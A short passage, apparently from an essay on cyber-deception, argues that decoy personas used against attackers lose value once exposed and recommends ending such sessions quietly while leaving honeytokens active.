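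The evidence for deterrence concerns warnings and decoys in general. A company can get much of that effect from a few honeytokens and a public statement that it uses them, so continuing a conversation the attacker no longer believes adds little deterrence. Attackers can also share a discovered persona's server names, account numbers and phrases, which may make later personas easier to recognize. Pasquini and colleagues call deception a depreciating asset for this reason. The operator should let an exposed session end with an ordinary timeout, leave its honeytokens active in case someone tries them, and give the next persona a new story.
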